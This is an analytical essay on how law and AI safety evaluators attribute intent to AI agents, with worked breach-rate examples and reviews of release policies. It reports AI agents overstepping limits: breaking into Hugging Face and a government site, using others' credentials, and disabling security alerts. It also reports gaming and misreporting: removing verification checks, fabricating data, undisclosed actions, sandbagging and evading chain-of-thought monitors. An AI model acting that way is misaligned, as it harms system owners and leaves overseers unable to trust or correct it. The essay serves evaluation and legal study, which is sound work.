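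When many agents form similar plans, an evaluator should state the condition under which the rate applies, because the rate can vary greatly depending on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched and about 58% of those that used the board, and they belonged to a group in which over 90% of the long-standing members joined the attack. These figures are all correct, but the most useful forecast is that an agent with an impossible task, plenty of time and contact with others that are already attacking will probably join them. The evaluator should also note that the 533 decisions were not independent, since one discovery set off most of them.

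When a few agents plan and others follow, the evaluator should assess them separately. A planner that chose the attack as a means has direct intent. A follower may have known only its own small part, so the evaluator should ask what it was aware of. The evaluator can replay a follower with the planner's messages removed, and again with a message from the planner calling off the work. If the follower still carries on, it was not merely following the planner.

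When agents act on a joint plan, the evaluator should report on the group as well as its members. The report should cover what the agents were jointly trying to achieve, how they divided the work, and what happened when one of them objected or dropped out. The evaluator can test how robust the plan is by removing a member and seeing whether another takes over its part. Each group should also count as a single observation. Ten separate groups of 100 agents would give far more evidence about how often such plans arise than one group of 1,000, and so far the evidence from the Hugging Face attack amounts to a single group.

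## How the law assigns intent to software

Courts decide what people intended without seeing inside their heads. Ashton recounts that in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case of the 1980s, the trial judge told the jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off". They had to infer the defendant's intent from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. An investigator with an agent's log has to infer the agent's intent in much the same way.

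When jurors infer an intent, they are making a claim about someone's state of mind, and the claim can be wrong. Courts can also *impute* an intent to an actor without any finding about its state of mind. In 1909, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a railway company could be guilty of a crime its employees had committed for it. Because a company has no mind, the court treated an employee's intent as the company's.

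Under the "collective knowledge" doctrine, an American court can pool what several employees knew. If one employee of an AI company knows that a test environment is connected to the internet, and another knows that the model tends to look for passwords, the company may count as knowing both facts, even if the two employees have never met. Courts also treat people who deliberately avoid learning something as if they knew it, a doctrine called wilful blindness.

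Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), conclude that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been a description of inner states. The law uses it to decide which promises bind people, how much blame they deserve and when they owe others extra care. On this view, a court can ask whether treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular rule, without deciding whether the agent really intends anything. Treating the conduct as intentional may serve the purpose of a rule on compensation but not of one on punishment.

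This argument applies better to imputed intent than to inferred intent. Jurors who infer a purpose from a man's repeated attempts believe he actually had it. A court learns nothing new about a company by imputing intent to it, so the imputed intent gives a safety evaluator no extra reason to expect the conduct to recur.

Courts have already had to find the state of mind behind a program's actions. Ashton describes *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case in which a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left B2C2's trading program almost alone in the market. The program traded at about 250 times the going rate, a price B2C2's programmer had set nine months earlier for use when the program had no market data. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake B2C2 had known about. Because the programs were deterministic, the court asked what the programmer had known when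 he wrote the code. It found no proof he knew that anyone accepting the price would be doing so by mistake, so Quoine lost that argument. This approach is hard to extend to an agent that learned its behaviour, because nobody chose the particular act in advance.

### A definition for algorithms

Ashton's 2021 paper tries to define intent in a way that both courts and programmers could apply to a learned agent. It starts with ten requirements. The agent must face a world with a measurable state, choose actions that can change that state, and bring about results by acting. There must be workable notions of likelihood and cause, and it must be possible to model how actions change the world. The agent must have its own model of this kind, and there must be another model, accepted as accurate, to compare it with. The agent also needs plans and at least one state of the world that it prefers to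 others. An algorithm that tries random actions early in its training doesn't meet these requirements, because it is only learning what its actions do.

Ashton then lists 12 properties that a good definition should have. Several carry over the legal grades of fault, but others concern timing and success. An intention must exist when the agent acts and cannot be added afterwards. It doesn't depend on whether the act succeeds. It does require some act, since a person who only daydreams about winning the lottery does not intend to win it.

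The definitions themselves are as follows:

| Type of intent | The agent intends a result *x* by doing *a* if ... |
|---|---|
| Direct | it could have acted otherwise, it can observe or infer *x*, it foresees that *a* can cause *x*, and either it aims at *x* or it thinks some alternative was less likely to cause *x* |
| Means to an end | it directly intends another result *y*, *a* is among the actions it takes to get *y*, *a* causes *x*, and *y* can't happen without *x* |
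| Oblique | it intends *y* by doing *a*, and is almost certain that *a*, or *a* together with *y*, will also cause *x* |
| Ulterior | it foresees a situation in which it would intend *x* by doing *a*, and it is already committed to doing *a* if that situation arises |

The words "together with *y*" in the definition of oblique intent cover plans that will probably fail. Suppose the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money has a bomb with only a 10% chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are unlikely given that he plants it, but almost certain if the plan succeeds, so he obliquely intends them. He would still obliquely intend them if police had sold him a fake bomb, because only his own estimate of the probabilities counts.

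The last part of the definition of direct intent is too broad. Ashton includes it because courts infer aims from choices, as when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But it also implies that a driver who foresees a tiny risk of hitting a cyclist directly intends to hit the cyclist, because staying at home would have been less likely to cause that result. Ashton notes a version of this problem, in which a self-driving car never leaves the garage, and suggests weighing the risk against the car's task when using the definition to control an agent. The definition itself doesn't include this weighing, so it counts recklessness and much ordinary risk-taking as direct intent. An evaluator would do better to drop the last part and establish the aim by experiment, for example with the fixed-outcome test.

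### An agent in a supplier's system

Suppose a purchasing manager asks her company's AI agent for a report comparing suppliers' prices. One supplier keeps its price list behind a login. The agent finds an old password in a shared folder, logs in, copies the list and finishes the report. Nobody had told the agent to do this or forbidden it.

Under Ashton's definitions, the agent directly intends to finish the report, and logging in is its means. But the definitions require the login to be necessary for finishing the report. If the agent could have emailed the supplier for the prices, the login was not strictly necessary, and on a literal reading the agent would not count as intending it. The condition makes more sense if "necessary" means necessary to the plan the agent actually followed.

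Whether the agent intended an *unauthorised* entry depends on what it believed. English courts judge an attempt on the facts as the defendant believed them to be. Ashton gives the example of a man who smuggled cannabis into Britain thinking it was currency, which he wrongly believed was illegal to import. He was not guilty of attempting to import a prohibited drug. By the same reasoning, an agent that sincerely believes the supplier's system is a simulation doesn't intend to enter a real one. Conversely, an agent that breaks into a simulated system while believing it is real has a burglar's intent, though no one lost anything.

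Even a clear finding of intent would not make anyone guilty. The agent is not a legal person, so it can't commit a crime, and Ashton points out that helping or encouraging a crime is an offence only if there is a crime to help. The manager would be guilty if she had told the agent to break in, since the agent would then be just her tool, but she only asked for a report.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how intentional a system's behaviour looks, without claiming that it has a mind. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives the system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

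- **Purpose** is keeping to a stable objective.
- **Foresight** is anticipating consequences.
- **Volition** is starting things without a prompt.
- **Temporal commitment** is persisting over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence** is matching means to ends consistently.

The average puts the system in one of five levels, with cut-offs at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Higher levels call for closer oversight, such as human approval of important actions. For example, Chiappetta and Mahari give an assistant that drafts contracts with little supervision a score of about 3.0, which is level 3.

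Suppose the purchasing agent scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0 because it had no idea whose system it was entering. Its average is 16 / 5 = 3.2, or level 3. Another agent knows whose system it is and scores 4 on foresight, but it is less persistent and scores 4, 3, 2 and 3 on the rest, so its average is also 3.2. The two agents get the same score even though foresight is what separates a mistake from a deliberate intrusion. An agent that stops and asks the supplier for access could also score 3.2, because the test rates the system's capacities, not a particular act.

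Chiappetta and Mahari suggest lowering a system's score by design, for instance by limiting how far ahead it plans to reduce its foresight. This might stop an elaborate scheme, but it could also produce an agent that enters a supplier's system without foreseeing the harm. They say that nobody has yet validated the proposed test and that its cut-offs are provisional.

### Judging without the agent's intent

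Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way that humans do, so liability that depends on intent might give immunity to anyone who uses them. Ayres and Balkin prefer objective standards, which compare conduct with an outside benchmark such as reasonable care, to looking for intent in the agent. In a summary for Oxford's law faculty, they add that the programs are not the responsible actors, so the law has to hold the people behind them responsible.

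The supplier's case would depend on whether a careful company would have given an open-ended task to an agent that could read old passwords. What the agent believed wouldn't matter, so the supplier wouldn't have to argue over what the agent's log means. This is probably the best rule for compensation.

An objective standard doesn't help with offences such as spoofing, Coscia's crime, where the conduct is wrong only because of the intention behind it. The benchmark is also hard to choose. Ashton cites Ryan Abbott's worry that if self-driving cars and people are held to the same standard, and the cars keep improving, human drivers will eventually be negligent however carefully they drive.

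### Tracing the agent's conduct to people

Gervais and Nay treat an agent's conduct as that of the human or company it acts for, its "principal". American law already does this for contracts, since a company can be bound by a deal its software made with no human watching. Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit while doing their assigned work. A company that gives its agent a broad instruction takes on the risk of how the agent uses that discretion, so the purchasing company would probably have to compensate the supplier.

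Criminal punishment requires more, so Gervais and Nay ask whether the people who decided to deploy the agent were reckless. If the developer saw in tests that the agent used passwords it found, and released it anyway, the developer may have consciously disregarded a serious risk. If the developer avoided running such tests, that could be wilful blindness.

They report two experiments to show what developers can now be expected to know. In one, an agent had to build a small web service with a login despite missing software, permission errors and other faults. It sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached a deal every time and regularly bluffed, inventing budget limits that were not in their instructions.

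These results are weaker evidence than Gervais and Nay suggest. Finding no switches in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the obstacles were technical faults, so the experiment did not test whether the agent would break a rule to get past an obstacle. Gervais and Nay also say that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human steering.

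For deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, they list five factors:

1. how much the system does on its own initiative
2. whether it persists in a goal
3. whether its design leads people to rely on it
4. how hard its behaviour is to explain
5. how risky the setting is

The purchasing agent rates high on initiative and persistence but low on reliance, because the supplier never dealt with the agent. Gervais and Nay don't say how to weigh the five factors, so two judges could apply them all carefully and still disagree.

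Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, object that an AI system can't be a legal agent, because agency requires consent and duties between two persons. They also think an AI system's autonomy weakens the control that makes employers liable. They propose using the system's design as evidence about the people who made and used it. What the system was built to pursue stands in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safeguards show whether the developer took enough care. The investigator then draws a graph of who influenced whom and marks each link as heavy, moderate or light.

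Their main example is close to the supplier case. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy protected material. The developer is strongly linked to the infringement if it rewarded the system for gathering data quickly and put legal compliance second, the system went ahead despite logged warnings of probable infringement, and its only safeguard was a simple list of blocked sites. The user is only weakly linked if the request was innocent, but strongly linked if it told the agent to get round access restrictions.

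This method works best when someone wrote the incriminating goal down. Developers train general-purpose agents on very many tasks, and a goal like "finish the task" is no evidence that anyone wanted the agent to use suppliers' passwords. In the supplier case, the method would attribute to the agent the choice of the login as a means, but no human would share that purpose, so the developer's fault would be recklessness or negligence at most. Mukherjee and Chang's account of foresight has the opposite problem of attributing too much to the developer. They suggest that a developer can't claim ignorance of risks described in its training data. But a large language model's training data describes nearly every known crime, so its developer would have foreseen all of them. They leave it to the courts to set limits.

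All these approaches need a person to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace those people. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human behind it, and making it a legal person would not supply one. Gervais and Nay also oppose personhood, because it could let the humans who control an agent shift blame onto something nobody can punish.

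Another option is to design agents to obey human laws, as O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI*. They warn that AI agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be crimes if humans did them. Such an agent would have to leave the supplier's login alone. For offences that depend on intent, it would also need a way to tell which of its own plans would count as intentional. Ashton's definitions could provide one, but Ashton warns that an agent might learn to get round them. Since intent requires a choice, an agent could arrange to have only one option left.

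### How ordinary people assign blame

Judges and jurors bring common sense to these questions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people judge a similar case. They told 50 people in the UK and US about an AI that hacks bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 80 as a cause of the losses and the user 42. For blame, they rated the AI 78 and the user 45.

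In the next experiment, with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied who had chosen what. Each cell gives the average rating of the AI, then the user:

| Who chose the goal and the means | Cause | Blame | Could foresee the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 62, 82 | 47, 87 | 52, 81 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose hacking | 80, 51 | 74, 50 | 69, 42 |
| The AI chose both | 78, 48 | 73, 49 | 69, 41 |

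The ratings reverse when the AI chooses the means, and hardly change when it also chooses the goal. That fits the legal rule that a means is directly intended, regardless of who set the goal. But participants still rated the user's blame at about 50 when the AI had chosen everything, and the AI's blame at 47 when it had only followed orders.

Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants about intent directly, but in the first experiment, 26% of participants' written explanations mentioned intent or foresight and 20% mentioned autonomy. Carro and Lagnado also told participants exactly what each party had done, which a real jury would have to work out from disputed evidence.

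When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI. Adding the developer to the story made participants see the user as less of a cause, but it did not have this effect for the AI. A jury might therefore put more blame on the agent than the law can act on, and a company could exploit this by stressing how independent its agent was. The earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review found mixed results, though. People blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, but in a farming scenario they blamed a robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision.

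### Prosecuting the makers

The break-ins of 2026 made this a practical question. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the AI companies (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

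Patel's standard requires direct intent by the developer. Nothing made public about the attack on Hugging Face or the incidents at Anthropic suggests that anyone at either company had such intent. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, called it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to do this. He added that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intent would be hard to attribute to its maker.

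Attribution would be much easier with a human employee. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to finish a test, a court could impute the engineer's intent to the company. But the engineer would have committed a crime, and an AI agent can't, so there is no guilty mind to impute. To treat the two cases alike, a court would have to extend the doctrine, and courts are usually reluctant to do that against a criminal defendant.

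A case based on recklessness is more likely. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the newspaper that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want anyone hurt but knew what a tiger might do. Gervais and Nay also mention the law on animals, under which keepers are strictly liable for known dangerous tendencies and nobody has to establish what the animal intended.

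A prosecutor would still have to prove that the company was aware of the risk. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", in effect denying that it was aware. This defence is more plausible for the first break-in than for later ones, because every developer can learn from each published incident report what its agents might do.

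## Whether intent helps to predict prohibited conduct

A developer about to release a policy has to forecast what it will do for thousands of customers, whereas a prosecutor examines something an agent has already done. An account of the agent's intent is therefore useful to the developer only if it improves that forecast or helps to prevent prohibited conduct.

### Three ways to judge a policy

An evaluator can run an agent on a set of tests and report how often it broke a rule. This requires no theory of the agent, but it gives the same weight to opening a private file as to deleting a company's database.

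An evaluator can estimate expected harm by multiplying the chance of each kind of breach by the damage it would do and adding up the results. This can reverse a ranking based only on how often agents commit breaches. Suppose one agent deletes irreplaceable files in 2% of tasks, at an average cost of $5,000 each time, and another skips a review step in 20% of tasks, at an average cost of $200 each time. The agent that deletes files costs its users an average of $100 per task, and the one that skips reviews costs them $40.

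The evaluator can also ask what the agent acts for, and under which conditions it would break a rule to get it.

All three approaches need an estimate of how often the agent will break the rule in real use:

breach rate = Σ P(*c*) × r(*c*)

Here *c* is a kind of situation, P(*c*) is how often customers put the agent in that situation, and r(*c*) is how often the agent breaks the rule in it. A count of violations in testing depends on the test suite's mix of situations, which may be very different from the customers' mix. A claim about intent is a claim about r(*c*), including for untested situations.

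### Two agents with the same score

Agents A and B each break a rule in 2 of 100 tests. A does so at random, while B does so whenever a task is blocked, meaning nobody could finish it within the rules. Two of the 100 tests were blocked. Suppose 20% of customers' tasks are blocked.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in the 100 original tests | 2 | 2 |
| Breach rate on blocked tasks | 2% | 100% |
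| Breach rate on other tasks | 2% | 0% |
| Expected breaches in 50 blocked tests | 1 | 50 |
| Breach rate in real use | 2% | 20% |

Over 10,000 real tasks, A breaks the rule about 200 times and B about 2,000 times. The evaluator could not have foreseen B's rate of about 20% from the usual error bars, because 2 breaches in 100 tests suggest a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%. Error bars account for chance in which tests are drawn, but not for drawing them from a mix of tasks that differs from the real one.

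Fifty tests on blocked tasks are far more than needed to tell the agents apart, because a single breach on such a task is 50 times as likely to come from B as from A.

The original tests already contained strong evidence. If A's two breaches fall at random, the chance that they land on exactly the two blocked tests is 1 in 4,950. An evaluator who sorted the results by whether the task was blocked would see this match. But an evaluator who sorted them by 5,000 irrelevant features, each present in two tests, would expect about one perfect match by luck. A guess about what the agent is trying to achieve helps by giving the evaluator a reason to look at blocked tasks first. The evaluator can then use the 50 new tests to check the guess.

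B can be the safer agent. Its breach rate in real use equals the share of tasks that are blocked, so if only 1% were blocked, B would break the rule half as often as A. Screening out blocked tasks would prevent B's breaches but wouldn't reduce A's. B may only need a way to give up without penalty, as in the Anthropic replays where a model quit once its instructions allowed it, whereas A needs backups and narrower permissions.

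Real agents are probably mixtures of the two. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, some agents took unsanctioned actions on tasks that looked impossible, but others did so when they had everything they needed.

Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* describes a case from June 2026 that looks like B. An OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending was blocked while looking for information and broke into an Australian government website. The Australian prime minister said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". That may be right, but one run can't establish it, so an evaluator would have to rerun the task with and without the blocks.

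### What a claim about intent can add

Some prohibitions refer to a purpose, so counting violations requires first deciding what the agent was trying to do. Deception is the main example. A model that wrongly reports a successful repair has made an error if it misread the test output, but it has lied if it knew the repair had failed and wanted the user to believe otherwise, even though the two reports may be identical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines sandbagging as "intentionally underperforming", so a low score alone doesn't meet the definition.

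Developers measure errors and dishonesty separately. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model, got 16.7% of a set of error-inducing prompts wrong at low reasoning effort, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor. It separately reports that Terra is more likely to disclose its limitations honestly. The drop in errors would be good news even if the model had become less honest, but an evaluator who combined errors and lies into one count of false statements would not notice the decline in honesty.

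Counting deception also requires a definition of it. Starace and colleagues cite a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception. They also describe the European Union's ban on AI systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The word "deceptive" normally implies a purpose, and the ban adds a test of harm, which may make it easier to enforce.

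The other argument for asking about intent is that knowing an agent's aim helps predict conduct that nobody has tested. If B breaks rules to finish blocked tasks, it should also be willing to use someone else's password, weaken a check or misreport the result, even if the tests covered only protected files. OpenAI has found similar conduct with adversarial audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's account, lists models that used someone else's credentials to complete a task, removed verification checks that were delaying the work, and made up substitute data without telling the user.

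Someone counting breaches rule by rule would treat these three as unrelated. An evaluator who suspected a single aim behind them would predict that a model caught committing one is more likely to commit the others. That prediction could be wrong, and testing it would take only a few dozen tasks in which the model is blocked and the easiest way around the block breaks a different rule each time. It is unclear from the summary whether the same models committed all three breaches.

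### The redundancy objection

The calculation for agent B needed only a conditional rule, "B breaks the rule when the task is blocked", and the share of tasks that are blocked. A sceptic can therefore argue that evaluators should find out under what conditions an agent breaks rules and how often those conditions occur, rather than what it intends.

The trouble is that several conditional rules fit B's results equally well:

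| Rule that fits the results so far | Blocked task, and the breach would finish it | Blocked task, and the breach wouldn't help | Unblocked task with a quicker, forbidden route |
|---|---|---|---|
| B breaks the rule after repeated error messages | breaks it | breaks it | doesn't |
| B breaks the rule when nothing else will finish the task | breaks it | doesn't | doesn't |
| B breaks the rule when that is the cheapest way to finish | breaks it | doesn't | breaks it |

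All 50 targeted tests belong in the first column of results, so they provide no evidence for one of these rules over another. The last rule fits only if none of the 98 unblocked tests offered a forbidden shortcut, and test designers rarely record that kind of detail. If 30% of real tasks offer such a shortcut, the last rule implies that B will engage in prohibited conduct in about half of all tasks (20% + 30%), while the other two still imply 20%.

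All three rules are conditional, as the sceptic can point out, but the lower two mention what the breach would achieve, and a policy that follows one of them meets something close to Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. So the word "intent" is redundant once an evaluator has the right rule. Until then, asking what the agent is trying to achieve is a good way to find rules worth testing, and it suggests tests in the other two columns that someone looking only for triggers might never run.

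The objection is stronger when the evaluator can sample the real mix of situations. If a developer can replay 10,000 genuine customer tasks in a sandbox, the breach rate in those replays is a good forecast, whatever caused the breaches. Intent then matters mainly for choosing a remedy and for predicting conduct in situations that will become common only later.

### Harm without intent

An agent can do serious damage without aiming at anything forbidden. In another case from HeadTopics, a user at OpenAI told an agent not to send messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include automatic monitoring notices and disabled the security alerts, apparently trying to obey. It would pass a test for harmful aims alone, even though it switched off part of the company's oversight.

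Ayres and Balkin's case for objective standards rests partly on this kind of gap, which is a good reason never to use a test of intent alone. But mistakes can also depend on conditions. An evaluator could give the agent 50 broad instructions, each of which would switch off a safeguard if read literally, and count how often it switches the safeguard off and how often it asks what the user meant. This would show how r(*c*) varies without assuming that the agent wanted the alerts off. The approach that works for B therefore also works for an agent that misunderstands, provided that the evaluator looks for false beliefs as well as aims.

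OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, used to list misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version combines them as failures originating with the model and adds manipulation by third parties to the list. He would have kept them separate. Combining them probably does little harm in a list of things to guard against, because a sandbox has to contain both. But it makes the list less useful after an incident, since clearer instructions would have helped the agent in the Slack case but would do little about an agent that understood its instructions and had another aim.

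### Wrong ascriptions

Attributing a harmless motive to an agent can lead people to stop investigating. In July, Anthropic claimed that its models attacked real systems because they thought they were in a simulation. If correct, this would have suggested a fairly easy fix, but replays later showed that the claim was mostly wrong.

Even a correct attribution of intent can make an agent seem safer than the evidence shows. Suppose the evaluator concludes that B breaks rules only on blocked tasks, and the developer releases it to customers who never set blocked tasks. B broke no rules in 98 tests on unblocked tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 100,000 tasks a day, that would allow about 3,000 breaches a day. The theory about B's aim may be good, but those 98 tests are its only direct support on the kind of task these customers set.

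A reasonable policy is to test an agent more when there is evidence that it has a harmful aim, using settings unlike those where the evidence turned up, but not to test it less when there is evidence that its aim is harmless. This takes time and will sometimes delay a safe agent, but a few hundred extra sandbox runs do little harm compared with releasing an unsafe one.

Evaluators can also assume that an agent intends to get round its safeguards. If the developer can show that the safeguards would still prevent serious harm, nobody has to decide what the agent actually wants. This becomes harder to show as agents become more capable, because the evaluator has to find an attacker at least as good as the agent to test the safeguards.

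### Do measured tendencies carry over?

Whether intent helps to predict prohibited conduct depends largely on whether a tendency measured in one setting predicts behaviour in another. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on four tasks, but all four involved stacking blocks. Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators require tests of three traits before release: how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues goals. Regulators could then cap these traits in sensitive industries, and insurers could charge more for agents that score high. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested this proposal.

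A cap on persistence could also restrict agents that follow the rules. An agent that tries every permitted route and then reports failure is very persistent, and so is B, but they act differently once the permitted routes run out.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026). It compared models' test scores with their behaviour in production and found that better scores tended to go with better behaviour. An exception was models that often "metagamed" (roughly, reasoned about how they would be evaluated), which respected warnings more often in production than in tests. They may have ignored some warnings in obvious tests because the warnings seemed fake. In that case the tests made these models look worse than they were, though tests can also make a model look better than it is if it behaves well because it has noticed the test.

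This result supports counting more than it supports attributing intent, because a test score is what carried over. The result is also a tendency across models, so a developer can use it to rank models but can learn little from it about how often any one of them will break a rule. A and B have the same score, so no correlation based on scores could distinguish them.

OpenAI's other methods supply different parts of the breach-rate formula. Adversarial audits find situations where r(*c*) is high, but HeadTopics notes that they don't show how often such behaviour occurs in real use. OpenAI also reruns anonymised real conversations with different models, which approximates the customers' P(*c*). This approximation may become less accurate after release, because people tend to give harder jobs to better models, so the share of blocked tasks could rise. OpenAI similarly notes that evidence good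 enough to trust one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

No published study seems to have tested motives in the same way, but the experiment would not be hard to design. One team would see only a model's violation counts, and another would also have time to work out its aims and conditions. Both would forecast whether the model breaks a rule on each of several hundred new tasks, and a third team would score the forecasts by average squared error, where 0 is perfect. For agent B, a team that forecast 2% for every task would score 0.19, and one that knew the overall rate of 20% would score 0.16. A team that had found B's condition and could recognise blocked tasks would score 0. If the team that studied motives did no better than the other on real models, the redundancy objection would hold in practice.

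### What developers require before release

Current release rules mostly concern harm and capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could create new ones. A developer must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying a High system, and also during development for a Critical one. According to Help Net Security, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human involved. A model can meet this definition without intending to attack anything. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and later said the same of Terra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was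 revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

Safety cases also focus on harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a common definition of a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular deployment. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. These standards are narrower than expected harm, since an agent that causes many small losses could meet them.

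Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's guidelines include penalising models that exploit their training environments and tracking whether they recognise tests, with thresholds that would block further progress.

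On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", and also mentioned how it described its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model exceeded its scope by carrying on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes by using outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

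The same model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Agent B poses this problem, and careless training to fix it could produce an agent that gives up at the first error message. That agent would break no rules on blocked tasks, but it would fail many tasks it could have finished properly.

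OpenAI's stated reasons for stopping the release describe what the model did, and none depends on why it overstepped. Only the word "deceptive" suggests a motive, but a model can also fail to disclose what it did because it lost track of a long task. Stopping the release was right whether the model intended to deceive or lost track. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause afterwards, and a finding about motive would be useful in that investigation.

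On November 17, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes its system card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. However, the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone can't show whether he is right, but the new model's extra signs of test recognition are a reason to trust its scores less than the earlier model's.

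Monitoring may become a criterion in its own right. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an OpenAI essay proposing that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models.

The closest thing to an intent standard is in an outside assessment that OpenAI commissioned in November. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

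- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The agent that disabled the security alerts could be consistent with all four claims, because it apparently misunderstood an instruction rather than working against anyone. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will separately assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The monitoring assessment is more likely to catch that kind of failure, if it checks whether the alerts are still on.
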